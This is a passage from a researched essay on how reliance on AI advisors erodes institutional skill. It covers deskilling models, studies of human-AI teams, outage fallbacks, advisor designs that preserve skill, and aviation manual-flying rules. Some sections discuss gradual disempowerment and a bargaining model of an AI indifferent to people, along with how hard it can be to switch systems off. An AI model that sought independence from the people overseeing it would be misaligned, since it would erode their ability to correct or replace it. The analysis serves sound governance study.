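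The worked example also holds the AI's quality fixed at $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ rises to 1.5, the patient manager sets AI use at 0.375 and output settles at 1.047, higher than without AI, but the worker's unaided skill falls to 0.625. A better AI can therefore remove the loss of output while increasing dependence on it, and that dependence is harmless only if the AI never fails. The long-run losses Huang and Vishnoi describe likewise rely on the assumption that a person who keeps practicing will eventually outperform the AI. Where that is no longer true, practice has to be justified as a fallback, and whether a fallback is worth maintaining is a separate question.

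Perhaps the weakest assumption is that using AI teaches people nothing. Caosun and Aral concede that a programmer who delegates routine code may get better at designing systems or evaluating the AI's work. They propose testing their predictions during AI outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied outages in customer support and found that agents who had used the AI for a few months worked faster during them than they had before they got it. This comparison covered only speed, but it is a reason not to apply the model to every job. Dependent users keep some skill in a version of Huang and Vishnoi's model where people learn from the AI's answers, but the two separate outcomes remain.

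### What researchers have measured

None of these models uses values estimated from an office with an AI advisor. The short-term gain in output, such as the 15% in customer support, is the best-measured part. Caosun and Aral say that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not directly observable, but they suggest a rough test. If experienced staff use the AI more than juniors do on the same task, the AI probably rewards skill.

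Researchers have measured forgetting in other kinds of work, and the results vary widely. In the meta-analysis of physical skills, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months. Benkard's estimate for the aircraft factory implies that it would lose half of its experience after about 17 months without production. Neither figure measures how quickly an analyst loses the ability to judge a supplier.

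Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate the values for a real group of people. An employer would record what share of tasks the group delegates, give its members randomly chosen tasks to do alone, and compare their results with the AI's over time. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the method only with synthetic data. Until someone tries it in an office, the models are useful for seeing who has a reason to neglect skill, but not for predicting how much skill will be lost.

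### How a public agency differs from a firm

A ministry will probably exist in thirty years, but the head of a unit may leave in two. Urban points out that British officials change jobs often, so a unit head could easily behave like the impatient manager even if the ministry's interests are closer to those of the patient one. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses or promotions to how their staff's skills develop over several years. A civil service that can't pay large bonuses could still use promotions.

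Singh and colleagues assume standard wages, which is more realistic for a civil service with fixed pay scales than for many firms. A ministry that can't match a bank's salaries could attract good analysts by offering work that teaches them skills. It has less reason to do so if few other employers want those skills. Caosun and Aral expect workers with few good job options elsewhere to have little say in how their employer uses AI, and an expert on power-grid suppliers may be in that position.

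Job moves also have a different effect inside government. If a trained analyst leaves the ministry for the energy regulator, the state keeps her skill, although the ministry paid to train her. Each agency still has a reason to let others do the training, but a central government could fund it for all of them. Competing firms would find this harder to arrange.

Public agencies may find the loss harder to notice than firms do. A firm whose output fell from 1.2 to 0.9 would probably lose customers to a competitor. But nobody else assesses grid suppliers for the minister, and if a bad supplier causes a blackout years later, most of the damage will fall on the public rather than on the unit's budget. So even a patient head of unit could undervalue analysts who can work without the AI.

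## Which skills are worth keeping when the AI does the work better?

Undervaluing a skill is a mistake only if the skill is worth something, and nobody misses most of the skills that offices have lost. Few would spend money to bring back shorthand or long division. An airline whose pilots have become clumsy at navigating by radio beacons may reasonably accept that.

Keeping a skill also takes time. If the ministry's twelve analysts each spent half a day a week writing assessments without the AI, the unit would lose more than one full-time analyst's work. In medicine, practicing without AI may harm patients. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found a polyp of 5 millimeters or more in about three more patients per 100 when they used AI than after they stopped. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, such doctors would miss more polyps when they worked without AI to stay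 in practice, and some polyps become cancer.

### When people make a better AI worse

People can also make the AI's work worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered the result by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the people were better alone.

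One study in the analysis used AI systems of equal accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one will often overrule the AI when it is right.

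These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most of them tested simpler systems than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found a loss with generative AI. They pooled 420 papers, and in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, humans and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so some of the data may be wrong. The agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two share almost no studies.

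Some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 medical cases in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did best, particularly on open-ended questions. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

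The results are a good reason not to have a weaker person amend each of a stronger AI's decisions. They don't show whether that person should still be able to decide alone, because the experiments measured the quality of the work and not what people could do later without the AI. An institution can accept the AI's advice unchanged in ordinary cases and still employ people who could do the work without it, but it needs a reason to pay for their skill.

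### A fallback for when the AI is gone

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government believed a tester had found a dangerous way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said the tester had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

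Fable 5 was available again worldwide by July 1. Mythos 5 returned only to American organizations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A foreign ministry that relied on Mythos 5 would have been without it for longer, through no fault of its own and no fault in the model.

The episode shows that an AI advisor can suddenly become unavailable, but it is weaker evidence that people must be able to take over. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the company's other models would stay available, and competitors' models remained available too. The reviewer in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had to stop one software project because the older Claude models were much less accurate at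 it. But most offices could presumably have carried on with a slightly worse model, and the cheapest fallback is often a second AI from another company.

An office needs human skill when the second AI fails too, for example in a cyberattack on its network, or when the government restricts several models at once. Such restrictions are plausible, since AP reports that OpenAI also limited its newest model to government-approved customers that June, at the administration's request. In October the government still had not published its framework for vetting models, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders don't know which models the framework covers.

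To serve as a fallback, people therefore need to keep the ability to do urgent work from start to finish, but not work that can wait. The case for a fallback weakens as AI becomes more reliable, as in Singh and colleagues' model. However, the government withdrew the June AI models because of what they could do, so political interruptions could become more common as AI models improve.

### Does checking need the ability to do the work?

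Checking an AI's work often takes less skill than doing the work. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that flags possible threats for security staff. If it flags an unarmed person, someone who looks at the video can see that there is no weapon, even if nobody could have watched all the footage. Similarly, a clerk who doesn't know how to decide a claim can still confirm that a payslip shows the amount an AI has quoted.

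Omissions are harder to catch. An analyst can notice that an assessment omits a sanctions risk only if they know that this kind of supplier often carries one. People seem to learn such things mainly by doing the work, as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did by fixing their own errors. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that requiring reviewers to review everything can give false assurance if they lack this skill.

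A better AI also makes it harder for a checker to do more good than harm. Let $s$ be the share of sound drafts that the staff spoil. With $e$ again the share of drafts with a serious error and $c$ the share of those errors that the staff repair, checking improves the results only if

$$ec > (1-e)s.$$

Suppose the staff who check the drafts repair 60% of the errors. If 10% of the drafts contain an error, checking is worthwhile as long as the staff spoil fewer than 6.7% of the sound drafts. If only 2% contain an error, the limit drops to 1.2%.

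As AI improves, having everyone check every draft becomes less useful and eventually does more harm than good. Auditing a random sample stays useful for longer, because it shows how the AI goes wrong without letting people introduce errors into the other drafts. Auditors need the full skill, since they have to work out their own answer before looking at the AI's, but an institution needs only a few of them. A second AI could do part of the auditing, though it may miss the same errors.

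### Goals and value judgments

An AI can estimate how many more mistakes a benefits office would make if it halved its waiting times, but somebody still has to decide whether the shorter waits justify the extra mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an office has lost control if its managers can no longer decide what to ask for, or change their minds, even if its AI carries out every instruction perfectly.

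The skill at stake is weighing how a decision affects different people. It takes some knowledge of the work, though nobody needs to calculate payments by hand. A manager who has never handled a claim may set a target that staff can meet only by rejecting the difficult cases.

A good reason to keep the skill is that the choice belongs to the public and the people it elects, even if an AI could predict what they would choose. That reason doesn't weaken as AI improves. Wood and Rebera argue that people can respond to situations in ways that no one can write down as rules, and that machines therefore can't match them. This is not a safe reason to keep the skill, because modern AI systems learn from examples and don't need written rules. In practice the skill may still fade, because an AI that drafts three options for a minister has already discarded the others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises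 the possibility that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects values that people alone would not have expressed.

### Answering to citizens

A person who loses her housing payment can reasonably expect someone to explain the decision and correct it if it is wrong. When one official writes a prompt, a model drafts the decision and two more officials approve it, it may be unclear who can do that. Open Forum's *AI's threat to "judgment capital"* asks who in such a chain takes responsibility for the judgment, not only for the process. The essay offers no data, but an official can sign a decision without understanding it.

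The person in charge can be accountable for work without being able to do all of it. A minister can answer for bridges she couldn't design because her engineers can tell her what went wrong. Similarly, most officials need to be able to explain a decision and recognize a serious objection, while a few need to be able to decide the case afresh. A more accurate AI should lead to fewer successful appeals, so the office may need fewer of these specialists. It will still need some, because citizens can't hold a model to account by voting it out or having it dismissed.

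### Changing or refusing a supplier

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the models' use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Foreign buyers have their own reasons to want to be able to stop relying on American AI. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes an industry source who expected foreign customers to hesitate to buy it if they thought Washington could disable it.

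*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can have the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. To replace a system, an agency needs people who can describe what it does, test rival systems on the agency's own cases and manage the changeover. When the Finnish accounting firm replaced its program, it lacked people who could describe what the program did.

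As AI improves, an agency's threat to go back to doing the work by hand becomes less believable, so its bargaining power will depend more on having a second supplier. The skill of comparing suppliers remains useful, because staff can test systems that are better than they are if they have enough past cases with known outcomes.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a longer-term argument about whole societies. It argues that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without them. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to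 them.

If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran much of the police and army, a state would lose many of its reasons to serve its people. This could happen without any AI seizing power, as each ministry and company adopted AI because it was cheaper or because its rivals had. One institution can't easily make up for another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, it gains power over citizens who used to fund it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the last stage, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but have lost the expertise to contest the AI's decisions.

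*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers several reasons for optimism. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that people's contribution would have to be worth more than the resources they need. Growth might make people very cheap to support, but that doesn't give an indifferent AI or government a reason to support them. Mohseni accepts that an AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, unless it wanted the same land and energy.

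A more practical objection is that laws and elections already make states look after people whose labor they don't need, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on many other citizens. Mohseni adds that someone has to enforce the law, and if AI systems do it, that protection depends on whether they care about people or are built to obey the law.

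The danger seems real, but its size is hard to judge because no state has ever been able to do without people. Even oil states need officials and soldiers.

### Would competence preserve influence?

Mohseni's model suggests that competence alone would not be enough. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let $\theta$ be the share of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and $x$ the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before AI, or to go on supplying that help, whichever is greater. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal that benefits both sides only if

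$$x < 1-\theta.$$

If the AI would keep 70% of its productivity without people, it will agree to give them anything less than 30% of the resources, which is enough if they need 20%. Once it would keep 90%, it will give up less than 10%, so no deal can meet their needs. People might still get enough by threatening to impose heavy losses on the AI, but the same threat becomes less effective as the AI produces more.

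Keeping a skill in practice can reduce the harm people would suffer if they stopped using the AI, but it doesn't make the AI, or the institution that runs it, depend on that skill. A caseworker who can still decide claims has little influence if no claim has to pass through her. In the model, people who would lose less from a breakdown get at least as good a bargain as those who would lose more, but once the AI is independent enough, even that doesn't restore what they had before.

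Human competence can keep a decision to delegate work to AI reversible for a while, if people also have the authority to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening democratic processes. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. Keeping some caseworkers in practice is not such a plan either, but it may prevent an office from discovering too late that it can't change course.

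### Sorting the skills of a benefits office

An office can let a skill go if people would still discover mistakes without it and another tool could quickly take over. It should make sure a few people keep the skill if cases can wait for a specialist but someone must be able to do the whole job. It should maintain the skill across its staff if they need it immediately, before anyone knows that a case is unusual. The table applies these criteria to an imaginary benefits office that uses an AI advisor.

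| Skill | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard payment by hand | Let go | A simple program can calculate it and expose errors |
| Drafting routine letters | Let go | Another model can take over within days |
| Deciding a hard claim from scratch, such as that of a self-employed parent with an irregular income | Keep in a few people | Appeals, audits and outages all require it |
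| Describing what the office needs and testing rival systems | Keep in a few people | The office can't change supplier without it |
| Noticing that a claimant can't wait | Keep widely | Only the person talking to her may see it |
| Explaining a decision and seeing when it doesn't fit the facts | Keep widely | Every claimant may need it |
| Weighing speed against accuracy and fairness | Keep widely among managers | They set the goals for everything else |

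The number of specialists depends mainly on how much work can't wait. Suppose the office handles 10,000 new claims a month, and 500 come from people with no money for food or rent. During an outage, it could pay existing claimants last month's amount and correct it later, which takes almost no skill. If an experienced caseworker can decide five urgent claims a day without AI, or about 100 a month, five people could handle all 500. Eight would be safer, since people fall ill and some leave, as the Finnish firm's key user did. Handling all 10,000 claims by hand would take 100 people. The eight need regular practice, but they don't have to be as accurate as the AI, because without them nobody would decide the urgent claims during an outage.

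If the office can't tell where a skill belongs, it should start by keeping a few people practiced in it, since it can drop the skill later but might need years to rebuild it. Summarizing case files is hard to place. Another model could easily do it, and experienced caseworkers would be glad to be rid of it, but recruits may learn from those files what a claim looks like when something is wrong. The office could stop assigning summaries to experienced staff and still give some to recruits.

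## Which ways of giving advice preserve the user's skill?

The benefits office could keep its eight specialists in practice by having them decide some claims without the AI. It could also change how the AI advises them, so that they do more of the thinking on the claims they handle with it. Most AI advisors present a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or edits it. Researchers have tested several alternatives, mostly on students and online volunteers.

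### Asking for the user's judgment first

An advisor can withhold its advice until the user has recorded her own answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for steps, such as checklists, that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 online volunteers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they saw them only after either answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

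When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people without AI. So forcing reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it, and it didn't change accuracy across all the questions. People also found the forcing designs more complicated.

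Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Recording the user's answer before she sees the AI's also gives the institution a small sample of her unaided performance each time. But she may try less hard when she knows the AI's answer is coming, as the mammogram readers who expected AI support seem to have done.

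### Evidence without a recommendation

The meal experiment measured automation bias, so it couldn't show whether anyone's own skill improved. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured that in three experiments. People judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, and each question depended on a fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. If $p$ is the share of questions a person got right at first and $q$ the share later, the improvement is

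$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

Someone who goes from 60% to 80% has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. (A different formula applies to people who got worse.)

| What the AI provided | Improvement with the AI | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
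| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People choosing meals made better choices while they had a recommendation, but they learned no more than when they were only told whether they had chosen correctly. Answering before they saw the recommendation didn't change that. They did learn when they got only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favored. A repeat of this experiment with new participants gave the same result.

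If the AI gives an explanation without a recommendation, users can't do what the Finnish accountants usually did, which was to benefit from the advice while skipping the explanation. But reading the explanation takes effort, and people who enjoy hard thinking learned more from this design than others did. The task was also easy, because the simulated AI was always right and someone who knows that avocados are fatty has little left to work out. An analyst who is given a fact about a supplier's debts still has much more to work out.

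Evidence is also more useful if people can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task. An advisor should therefore show the analyst the relevant line in the accounts rather than just say that the accounts look weak.

Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation. They describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues that compared two displays showing people their position on a map, one of which also had arrows showing where to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned more without the arrows. A device could instead use landmarks, as in "turn left after the church," though the experiment didn't test this. The driver might remember the route better because she would have to look at her surroundings, but the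 device would still choose the turns.

### Explaining the user's likely mistake

An explanation may teach more if it addresses the mistake the user was about to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. A model trained on other volunteers' choices predicted the most likely wrong answer, and the AI explained why its own choice was better than that one.

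After 14 of these tasks, everyone did five more without AI. Those who had seen the contrasting explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI. The comparison with the no-AI group probably overstates the benefit of AI help, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI's help but had no such rule for people working alone. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

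It is less clear that the prediction mattered. Contrasting the AI's choice with a random alternative produced a score of 41%, and the difference between that and 47% could be due to chance. The design also did not protect people from bad advice, since they followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. A ministry would also need a good record of its analysts' past errors to predict the next one.

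### Hints, questions and help that fades

An advisor can also give a hint before an answer, as the guarded tutor in Turkey did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, suggests that small obstacles to getting help matter. People asked a simulated AI for help more often when asking was easier, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they had reasoned on their own than to how often they had asked.

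An advisor can also ask questions instead of writing a draft. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their reasoning produced moderate gains. An advisor could ask an analyst why she trusts a supplier's delivery dates before it helps her write about them, though if she is stuck, she will need more help than questions alone.

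Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a tutor called CoMeT that adjusts its help to the learner's progress. It picks a decision that a computer program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount, and asks the learner to make it. If she can't, it gives a hint and then a contrasting example. After three attempts, it makes that one decision for her. Once she makes progress, it goes back to giving as little help as possible.

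In the experiment, 131 adults did one programming task with CoMeT, one with an assistant that wrote whatever they asked for and one with a tutor that only asked questions. Their average frustration, on a five-point scale, was 2.4 with CoMeT, 2.0 with the assistant and 2.7 with the question-only tutor. They sent CoMeT about 17 messages per task, compared with five for the assistant. The analysis covered only people who finished the tasks, so it may have missed the most frustrated. The experiment shows that people will tolerate this kind of help, but it doesn't show whether they learn from it, because they weren't tested later without AI.

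The best evidence on fading comes from a small study of CPR training, *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026). People who had full guidance throughout did better immediately afterwards, but those whose guidance had faded did better on a delayed test, so a manager who judged the training by the first test would have picked the wrong method. CPR is a physical skill, though, and a sensor can measure whether someone is pressing hard enough. An advisor can't so easily tell when an analyst is ready to judge a supplier with less help.

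*LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), a tool for workplace learning, avoids this judgment by restricting the AI's help as soon as the learner starts her own attempt. Nobody has yet shown that the tool improves her unaided work.

### Telling people how much they rely on the AI

All these designs change the advice itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to change how often people asked for complete answers, while keeping those answers available. In the study, 704 adults living in the United Kingdom practiced ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI.

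One group practiced without AI. The other four had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on request. After each problem, some participants got a short message about how much of the work the AI had done, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice next time. Others could earn points, which had no cash value, for correct answers: ten if they had used no AI or only general guidance, five if the AI had supplied an intermediate result, and one if it had supplied the complete answer.

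| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The points had no detectable effect on either outcome (odds ratios 0.66 and 0.76).

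The effect looks smaller in ordinary scores. The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, and the two AI groups without it averaged 60%, a difference of a third of a question. The evidence is also borderline. The researchers had specified in advance that they would test only for an improvement, and neither effect of feedback would have been quite significant in a standard statistical test, which allows for a change in either direction.

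With feedback, AI users did only about as well as people who had practiced alone. Even without feedback or points, the AI users' 62% was not significantly below the no-AI group's 65%, so there may have been little harm to repair. Maier and colleagues suggest that the assistant did little harm because people had to ask for complete answers. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did, whereas most AI users in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment mainly asked for answers. If that explanation is right, an institution could get much of the benefit by having its advisor give complete answers only on request.

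The feedback mainly made people less likely to ask for one complete answer after another. Those who had just asked for a complete answer did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The points made people consult the AI less overall, so they may have missed some useful hints. Feedback didn't make people better at predicting their test scores, so it may have worked as a reminder rather than by helping them judge their ability more accurately. Since the test came right after practice, no one knows whether the benefit lasts.

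### The study modes AI companies offer

In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of just providing an answer, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's Learning Mode are similar. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the company built the feature by giving its model special instructions, and accepted that the model would behave somewhat inconsistently.

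OpenAI also ran a randomized trial with more than 300 college students, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Students with ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used ordinary web resources. On a neuroscience exam, the difference could have been due to chance. The trial had no group using regular ChatGPT, so it can't show that study mode's guiding questions helped.

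The independent evidence comes mainly from people trying the products. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper about a rival teaching model, reports dozens of informal conversations with all three companies' modes, which often gave away answers, missed the student's context and wrote too much. A college writing teacher who tested ChatGPT's study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) found it good at correcting a specific math error. It also stated that it would not write the teacher's essay, but later rewrote the opening paragraph. Neither test measured whether anyone learned, and newer versions may behave better.

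### How people avoid the extra work

Students can also turn these modes off. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes a programming course in which 885 students had an AI assistant with a button that revealed the solution. Half of the students used the button at least once, and 14% used it on all three problems. Time pressure was among the main reasons.

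Removing the option to get an answer directly may not help. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an instructor's chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers. It worked very well for students who wanted to learn, but was useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away." A ministry has more control over its staff's computers than a teacher has over students' laptops, but analysts could still use an unrestricted model on their phones.

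Other people keep using the tool but do the minimum. After CoMeT's first question, the learner's next message resolved the issue only 37% of the time. Some learners pasted in their code or just wrote that everything was fine. Similarly, an analyst who must record a judgment before seeing the AI's can type "approve" every time and still produce a record that looks complete.

### One budget question, two advisors

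In an imaginary finance ministry, an analyst has to advise on a transport agency's request for $40 million to buy 100 electric buses. The agency expects to save $5 million a year on diesel, so the buses, which last 12 years, would pay for themselves in eight. She gives the request to an AI advisor and asks whether the ministry should fund it.

A plain advisor replies with a finished draft, noting that electricity will cost $1.5 million a year and replacement batteries another $10 million. Over 12 years, the buses will cost $50 million and save $42 million, so the advisor recommends refusal. The user asks for a shorter version, then a more polite one, and signs it after ten minutes. The figures are right, but she hasn't practiced finding a missing cost. She may also not have noticed that the recommendation assumes cleaner air is worth less than $8 million.

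When she asks the same question, an advisor designed to preserve her skill shows her the agency's cost table and asks what she would recommend and why. She writes that the ministry should fund the buses because they will pay for themselves in eight years.

The advisor points out that the agency's savings include only diesel and asks what the new buses will run on, without telling her that she is wrong. She looks up the price of electricity, subtracts $1.5 million a year and finds that the buses will save $42 million over their lifetime. That is still more than $40 million, so she keeps her recommendation.

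Many analysts would stop there, so in its next reply the advisor explains why the buses will cost $50 million instead of $40 million. The batteries last eight years, the buses last 12, and new batteries cost $100,000 per bus. The advisor gives her these figures because nothing in the request would have led her to them, and she works out the $8 million shortfall herself.

She then asks whether cleaner air is worth that much. The advisor gives her evidence on the health effects of diesel fumes and the number of people living along the routes, but makes no recommendation. She decides it is worth the money and writes the advice.

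Finally, she asks the advisor to check her page. It corrects one sum and notes that she found the electricity cost after a hint and that it supplied the battery cost itself. On the next vehicle request, it will wait to see whether she looks for running costs unprompted.

All this might take 40 minutes instead of ten. If she worked this way on one request in five, her average would rise to 16 minutes. She could ask for the finished draft at any point, and the advisor would provide it and record that she had asked. The experiments give some support to the individual steps, but none tested the whole sequence.

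### Would this work for experts under deadline?

Almost all the participants in these experiments were learning something new, and they were usually tested within minutes. None of the experiments measured whether experienced people keep a skill for years, which institutions also want, and the best design for experienced people may be different. Gajos and Mamykina's volunteers learned no new facts from recording an answer before seeing the advice. But experts already know the facts and need practice using them, which answering first would give them if they took it seriously.

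Experts may also learn more than novices from an ordinary advisor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. When they later worked without it, senior lawyers did better but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see how a draft differed from what they would have written. If the result holds in other professions, institutions should use the more demanding designs mainly with junior staff.

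Deadlines are a harder problem. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues point out that friction is often acceptable in education but may not suit real decisions. An analyst who can't override the questions will probably use another tool when the minister is waiting. If she can override them, she will do so most often when she is busy, which in some offices is every day. Feedback like that in Maier and colleagues' experiment would be easier to accept, because it comes after the work and doesn't delay the answer. But an office that showed its analysts how often they had asked for a finished draft would still have to give them time to write some drafts themselves.

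## Which rules and routines keep an institution able to work without its AI?

For decades, airlines have had to find time for pilots to practice flying without automation. Pilots usually take off and land by hand but leave most of the flight in between to automation. Regulators therefore require simulator sessions and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

### What regulators ask of airlines

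US airlines must use simulators to train their pilots to fly by hand at low speed, during an instrument departure and arrival, and after losing reliable airspeed readings, which is how the Air France accident began. In Europe, pilots must spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), an article by eye doctors and Lufthansa safety staff. Pilots must also pass regular checks, and those who fail can't carry passengers until they have retrained and passed.

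Flying by hand with passengers on board is mostly voluntary outside takeoff and landing. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and to leave the decision to the captain. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) and asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practice. European airlines' own policies range from using full automation whenever possible to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

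The Airbus simulator study found that pilots who had flown recently were more precise, so more practice should help, but encouragement may not produce more practice. In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to promote manual flying. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA couldn't tell how often pilots flew by hand or whether its advice had changed anything. *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Airlines can't fully control this, because certain procedures and high-altitude routes require the autopilot.

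The FAA warns that the compulsory checks may not reflect pilots' skill in other situations, because pilots know many of the hand-flown exercises so well. In a 2010 study summarized in the Inspector General's report, pilots averaged 3.2 points out of 5 on takeoffs and 2.4 on holding patterns, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard, though they had presumably passed their regular checks. The FAA now recommends surprise exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

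Nobody seems to have shown that rules on manual flying prevent accidents. Flying has become much safer over the same decades, but better automation accounts for much of the improvement. The strongest reason to copy aviation is that it tests people without the automation and acts on the results.

### The Navy's sextants

The US Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s. The Navy stopped training the fleet in it in 2006, then resumed training ships' navigators in 2011. The academy brought back short lessons in 2015. Celestial navigation still works if an enemy jams GPS signals or attacks the satellites.

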